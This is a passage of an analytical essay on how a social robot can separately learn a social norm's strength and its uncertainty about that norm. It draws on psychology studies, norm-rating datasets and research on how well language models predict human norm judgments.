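A skeptic can reply that this matters little for everyday tasks. Jackson and Williams write that asking before any moral reasoning causes no problem in most harmless situations. A robot that makes the wrong choice about whether to beep in a corridor, for example, might annoy someone for a moment.

The skeptic is partly right. Suppose every benefit and penalty in the library is a tenth as large, but asking a question still subtracts 0.5. An announcement is then worth 0.5, and the penalties are 1 in case A and 0.4 in case B. The answer to the robot's question in case A is worth only 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 lost by asking. The robot should therefore speak without asking in both cases, and it would lose nothing by storing a single number.

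This reply is weaker when the robot repeats the task, because the same answer is worth 4 units over 20 deliveries, and more if several robots share it. The gain is still small, though, and a designer could reasonably decide that a simple robot with a few harmless tasks does not need the extra quantities.

The reply is weakest for a robot that stores trivial and serious norms on one scale. People often mention trivial norms, but a robot may go for years without hearing anyone mention a serious one. If every confirmation raises a norm's number, the trivial norms rise the most. In the earlier example, ten remarks raised the norm against noise from 0.4 to 0.79. Suppose the robot also stores 0.75 for keeping the fire exit clear, a rule nobody has mentioned since the robot was installed. If it must either beep to get people out of its way or wait in the fire exit, it will now wait.

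## Whether a robot can learn the two apart from the evidence it gets

A robot can store a norm's strength separately from its uncertainty about the norm only if it can learn both. People rarely tell it either one. Its evidence is mostly what they do and say, and much of that fits a weak norm and an uncertain one equally well.

### Three explanations for 60% compliance

Suppose the delivery robot watches people enter a library's reading room, and 60% come in silently while 40% say hello to the room. There may be a mild norm of silence that everyone knows and each visitor follows about 60% of the time. Or there may be a strict norm that only 60% of visitors have heard of. Or the visitors may belong to two groups, one that insists on silence and one that considers it rude not to greet people.

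Under all three explanations, the next visitor has a 0.6 chance of entering silently. The odds between the explanations therefore stay the same however many people the robot watches, and it needs another kind of evidence to tell them apart. More evidence helped in the earlier calculation with ten visitors because those hypotheses predicted different rates of silence.

| What the robot could observe | Mild norm, known to all | Strict norm, known to 60% | Two groups |
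|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors who enter silently | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Visitors who say hello on exactly one of two visits | 48% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Reactions to a greeting | Slight frowns | Strong objections from those who know the norm | Strong objections from one group, approval from the other |
| What people who say hello do when they hear of the norm | Nothing new, since they knew it | Apologize and stop | Dispute it |

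The 48% is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, which assumes that visitors decide independently each time. If some people always ignore a mild norm and others always follow it, watching each person twice would not help, and the robot would have to rely on their reactions.

The same ambiguity appears in real data. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests how norms affect which object people think a robot should fetch. For example, someone who is cooking asks for "the spatula", and the norm is to cook with clean tools. For the norm with the most test questions, 58.6% of 145 answers fully matched the choice the norm favors. The paper concludes that people apply some norms more strongly than others. But participants could also have missed the norm or doubted that it applied to the scene.

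### What each kind of evidence is good for

Malle and colleagues divide the evidence for norms into four kinds: explicit instructions, patterns of behavior, the consequences of behavior, and social approval or disapproval.

A robot can learn about every quantity from instructions. "Everybody here is making a donation" describes prevalence, while "required" and "suggested" express different strengths. But communities post few of their norms on signs, and people may state them aloud even less often.

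By observing people, a robot mainly learns how common a behavior is. It learns little about prohibitions, because people who comply with one usually do nothing that the robot could see. A common behavior may also reflect only a shared preference, like putting milk in coffee. Malle and colleagues suggest uniformity as a clue that a norm is involved, since people at an ice cream stand queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in different ways.

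The consequences of people's actions can help a robot tell norms from desires. Everyone would rather get their ice cream immediately, so people who wait are giving something up, probably because of a norm. The size of the sacrifice is also some evidence of the norm's strength. If a visitor stays silent when a phone call would be worth 3 units to them, their reasons for silence must outweigh those 3 units. But these reasons could include a personal liking for quiet, so the sacrifice does not measure only the community's demand.

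Disapproval is the best evidence of a norm's strength because it comes in degrees, from a glance to yelling. It can also make a robot more confident that a norm exists while lowering its estimate of the norm's strength. Suppose a robot gives probability 0.5 to there being no norm against noise, 0.25 to a weak norm with a penalty of 4, and 0.25 to a strict norm with a penalty of 10. It speaks, and somebody frowns slightly. Suppose the chance of a slight frown is 0.05 without a norm, 0.5 under the weak norm, and 0.2 under the strict one, which would more often provoke a rebuke. The robot's probabilities then become 0.125 for no norm, 0.625 for the weak norm, and 0.25 for the strict one.

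The probability that some norm exists rises from 0.5 to 0.875, while the average penalty if a norm exists falls from 7 to about 5.7. A robot that stored only the expected penalty would see it rise from 3.5 to 5, but could not tell that the frown had made a strict norm less likely relative to a weak one.

A robot can observe disapproval only after somebody violates the norm. Approval can't replace it as evidence, because people aren't praised for following a norm such as standing in line.

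Malle and colleagues propose estimating a norm's strength by combining its prevalence with the intensity of demands and sanctions. As a first approximation, they treat strength as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of the consequences. This would be risky in the reading room, because the robot would count 60% compliance as a sign of a weak norm even if the norm was strict and the other 40% of visitors had never heard of it. They also warn that a robot that learns only from behavior can miss differences between groups. For example, a robot watching a classroom might conclude that the teacher keeps violating the norms that the students follow.

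The later paper *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives strength and prevalence separate parameters, each of which can have its own interval, so the width of an interval around strength does not have to represent prevalence. However, its experiments again measure prevalence by what people say, which gives an endorsement rate. The paper also says that researchers still need to find out how strength relates to prevalence and agreement.

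### People can agree that a norm is weak

If people always disagreed about weak norms, a robot could hardly tell weakness from disagreement. Malle's four online studies of words such as "frowned upon" and "required" provide evidence that people can agree about them. Participants judged words for prescriptions, which say what one should do, or for prohibitions. The last column of the table shows how closely an average participant's answers correlated with the whole group's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

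| Study | People analyzed | Task | Correlation with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | Rank 23 terms by strength | 0.60 for prescriptions, 0.76 for prohibitions |
| 2 | 393 | Rate 10 to 13 terms from 1 to 10 | 0.75 for both |
| 3 | 196 | Rate 12 or 13 terms from 1 to 11, imagining that they are joining a new community | 0.57 for prescriptions, 0.68 for prohibitions |
| 4 | 190 | Rank eight terms, then rate them from 1 to 11 | 0.74 to 0.83 |

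The rankings and ratings in the first two studies put the terms in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. In the second study, a term's average rating barely depended on which other terms appeared with it. Malle chose terms from the fourth study whose average ranks and ratings were clearly distinct, which produced five grades on each side.

| Grade | Prescription | Average rating | Prohibition | Average rating |
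|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggested | 5.4 | Frowned upon | 4.3 |
| 2 | Encouraged | 6.3 | Objectionable | 5.9 |
| 3 | Called for | 7.3 | Unacceptable | 7.3 |
| 4 | Expected | 8.9 | Barred | 9.5 |
| 5 | Required | 10.3 | Forbidden | 10.6 |

When someone says that an action is frowned upon, listeners largely agree that the community only mildly discourages it. A robot that heard this from a librarian could become more confident both that the norm exists and that it is weak. But the participants rated words, not actual norms, so two librarians might still disagree about whether noise is frowned upon or forbidden. Malle also doesn't know whether the steps between grades are equal, so a designer can't convert the ratings directly into penalties.

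### Measuring strength and agreement separately

Social psychologists had a way to measure strength and agreement separately long before anyone built these robots. Jay Jackson used the Return Potential Model, described in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles* (1963), to study authority in four state mental hospitals. Staff from attendants to superintendents read about situations such as a patient asking to go home with his wife for three days. They rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from high disapproval to high approval.

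Plotting the average rating of each response gives a curve. The norm's intensity is the curve's average distance from indifference, in either direction, and measures how strongly people feel. Crystallization is how much they agree, which Jackson calculates from the variance of the ratings along the curve. A group can have high crystallization and low intensity, for example if everyone is indifferent.

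In the reading room, the model distinguishes between explanations that can't be told apart from behavior alone. Suppose visitors rate a spoken greeting from −4 to 4. The ratings below are invented.

| Explanation | Ratings | Average | Variance | Average strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild norm, known to all | Everyone gives −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict norm, known to 60% | 60% give −4, 40% give 0 | −2.4 | 3.84 | 2.4 |
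| Two groups | 60% give −4, 40% give 4 | −0.8 | 15.36 | 4 |

As in the example about finishing one's plate, the variance shows the division between the two groups, but the average does not. Jackson's intensity also misses it, because it is calculated from the averaged curve, where approval and disapproval cancel out. A designer could avoid this by averaging the absolute values of people's ratings, as in the last column.

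Later researchers merged the two measures again. *Opinions as Norms*, a telephone survey about how people communicate, multiplies intensity by crystallization to get "normative power". A mild norm that everyone shares can therefore have the same power as a strict norm that people disagree about.

Economists also ask people to rate how appropriate various actions are. In a common method developed by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, participants earn money if their rating matches the most common one. The distribution of ratings for an action might have a single peak at "somewhat inappropriate" if the norm is mild, or a peak at each end if the community is divided. But a participant who knows that the community is divided still has to choose one rating. An experimenter could avoid this by paying participants to estimate what share of people would choose each rating.

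Such ratings also show that strength can depend on who is acting. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated 11 ways of dividing money between a decision-maker and another person. They rated the divisions less appropriate when a language model decided on someone's behalf than when a human did, mainly when the other person got little. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every rating was lower for the model, the difference was 0.16 for the less generous divisions and 0.05 for the more generous ones. A robot that learns how strongly people demand something of each other may therefore underestimate how strongly they demand it of a robot.

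*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these efforts to record the two separately. Paid workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations. One rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". For each rule, workers recorded how good or bad the action is according to the rule, what share of people would probably agree with the rule, and how much cultural pressure there is for or against the action. Workers who disagreed with a rule could record its judgment faithfully and give it a low expected agreement.

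For one of their graphs, Forbes and colleagues multiply a judgment from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) by an agreement score from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (over 90%). An action that nearly everyone considers bad (−1 × 4) gets the same score, −4, as one that about half of people consider very bad (−2 × 2). They say the graph is only an illustration, and the dataset keeps the two numbers separate.

The agreement scores are workers' guesses about how much other people agree, not survey results. When 50 workers annotated each of 400 rules, women and people in cities expected more agreement than others did. A low score may therefore mean that a community disagrees or that the worker doesn't know what its members think.

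### Whether disagreement is a reason to doubt

Suppose the robot knows from good data that 60% of visitors object to greetings. A designer could treat the disagreement among visitors as doubt about whether the norm exists, or as a fact that makes the norm weaker.

The argument for reading disagreement as doubt is that people may be imperfect witnesses to a shared standard. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone who rates how appropriate a behavior is is mostly estimating what the community accepts, not stating a preference. If that is right, disagreement comes largely from error, and the robot should try to find out who is correct. This was also the assumption behind Dempster's rule when it was applied to the conflicting testimony on the bus.

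The argument for treating disagreement as weakness in the norm is that a norm exists because people demand it of each other. If 40% of people don't demand it, the total demand is lower, and a robot that has asked everyone has nothing left to find out. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which evaluates how well language models recognize moral values in texts, describes human disagreement as a form of uncertainty, but an inherent one, distinct from uncertainty that comes from the model.

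A norm can be strong even when people disagree about it. In at least some of Jackson's hospitals, staff felt more strongly about authority where they disagreed than where they agreed. Forbes and colleagues also found that some controversial judgments come with strong cultural pressure. If 60% of visitors are furious about greetings and the rest don't mind, calling the norm moderately strong would misdescribe every visitor.

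People's answers may differ because some are mistaken about a shared standard or because they belong to groups with different norms. One way to distinguish these cases is to tell people about the posted rule or what others think. Those who were mistaken should change their answers, while those whose groups have different norms may not.

The number of people present also matters to the robot's choice. If one reader is in the room, a 60% endorsement rate means that a greeting has a 0.6 chance of causing offense. If there are 20 readers whose views are independent, a greeting will probably offend about 12 of them, and there is a 96% chance that the number will be between 8 and 16. Disagreement thus acts like doubt about the norm when the robot deals with one person, but more like the norm's strength when it deals with a crowd, because the total harm is then fairly predictable.

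### Language models as a source of norms

Large language models are trained on far more text about norms than a robot could collect by asking people, so a designer might have the robot query a model. The robot could use a rating the model generates, the probability the model assigns to an answer such as "yes", or the share of "yes" answers over many queries. At a temperature of 1, the standard randomness setting, that share approaches the model's overall probability of answering "yes" as the number of queries grows.

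The ratings that language models state predict average human ratings well, at least for the United States. Strimling and colleagues used ratings from 555 Americans, who scored the appropriateness of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. Each scenario got about 40 ratings, and the researchers asked models to predict the averages. GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variation and were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings. GPT-5's predictions explained 91% and Claude Sonnet 4's explained 82%.

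The models also made some large mistakes. People rated reading in church 6.4 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so asking several would only partly correct such errors.

Even a perfect prediction of the average would not show whether people agree. The average of 4.6 for kissing at the movies could come from widespread indifference or from a divided public.

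The robot also has to know whose norms it is asking about. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey answers did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did better for kissing and flirting than for the ordinary behavior the delivery robot needs to know about, such as talking.

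When Eriksson and colleagues did not name a society, the models' ratings generally resembled their ratings for the United States. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. A robot in a much stricter society could therefore get a confident but wrong estimate of a norm's strength.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to measure how much people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, with 51,776 human judgments of whether the behavior was acceptable. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it. When people largely agreed, the models and the people gave similar shares of "acceptable" answers. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' shares differed from the human ones by 34 percentage points on average. For example, if half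 of the people found a behavior acceptable, a model might say so 84% of the time.

Giving the models varied ages and genders did not help. Combining answers from different models reduced the gap only to about 0.3 for evenly split dilemmas. Russo and colleagues improved the match much more by first giving a model values that people often mention in similar dilemmas, but their method requires human data.

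Other studies also found that models' responses vary too little. *InterSocialBench* (2026), which covers the social behavior of companion robots, found that models' choices were less diverse than people's, even when the number of responses was equal. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), which is not about norms, found that repeated model ratings varied less than human ratings. The model ratings also did not vary most for the posts that people disagreed about.

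Newer models may be even more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) asked 22 models about moral dilemmas, 60 times for each. For most developers, newer models chose to follow the moral rule more consistently than older ones. They also compared the models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas, classing each set of answers as favoring the rule, favoring a violation, or split. The highest match they list between any model and the people is 65%.

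Variation in a model's repeated answers is a rough sign that its answer is unstable, which is closer to doubt than to the strength of a norm. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much four models' verdicts varied when they judged the same situation several times. The more a verdict varied, the more likely it was to flip after a change to the description, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

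Treating the share of positive answers as a norm's value is therefore risky. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) does this. It scores a model's "good" answers as 1 and its "bad" answers as 0, averages them into a social norm, and models the uncertainty around the average separately. The result describes how the model judges people, but a robot could only guess that an average of 0.6 reflects a mild human norm.

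A robot can instead ask the model to state what share of people would give each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared this method with repeated sampling in 120 experimental settings. Stated distributions predicted human disagreement significantly better, while sampling better predicted the majority's answer. The robot could ask what share of visitors would object to a greeting and, in a separate question, how much those visitors would mind.

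Asking a model how sure it is may work less well. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models and people dilemmas about which patient should receive a transplant. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, but models almost never did, even when they had the option. In NormGym, Li and colleagues had a judge score 70,000 of the models' beliefs about norms for whether the content was right, but not for whether the models' confidence was justified.

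A designer could check a model's confidence locally. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 50 norms, and librarians confirm only 30 of them. The robot should then treat the model's 0.8 as about 0.6 for similar norms. This correction would not change the estimates of how strong the norms are. The librarians could help with those by saying whether violating each confirmed norm is frowned upon, unacceptable or forbidden.
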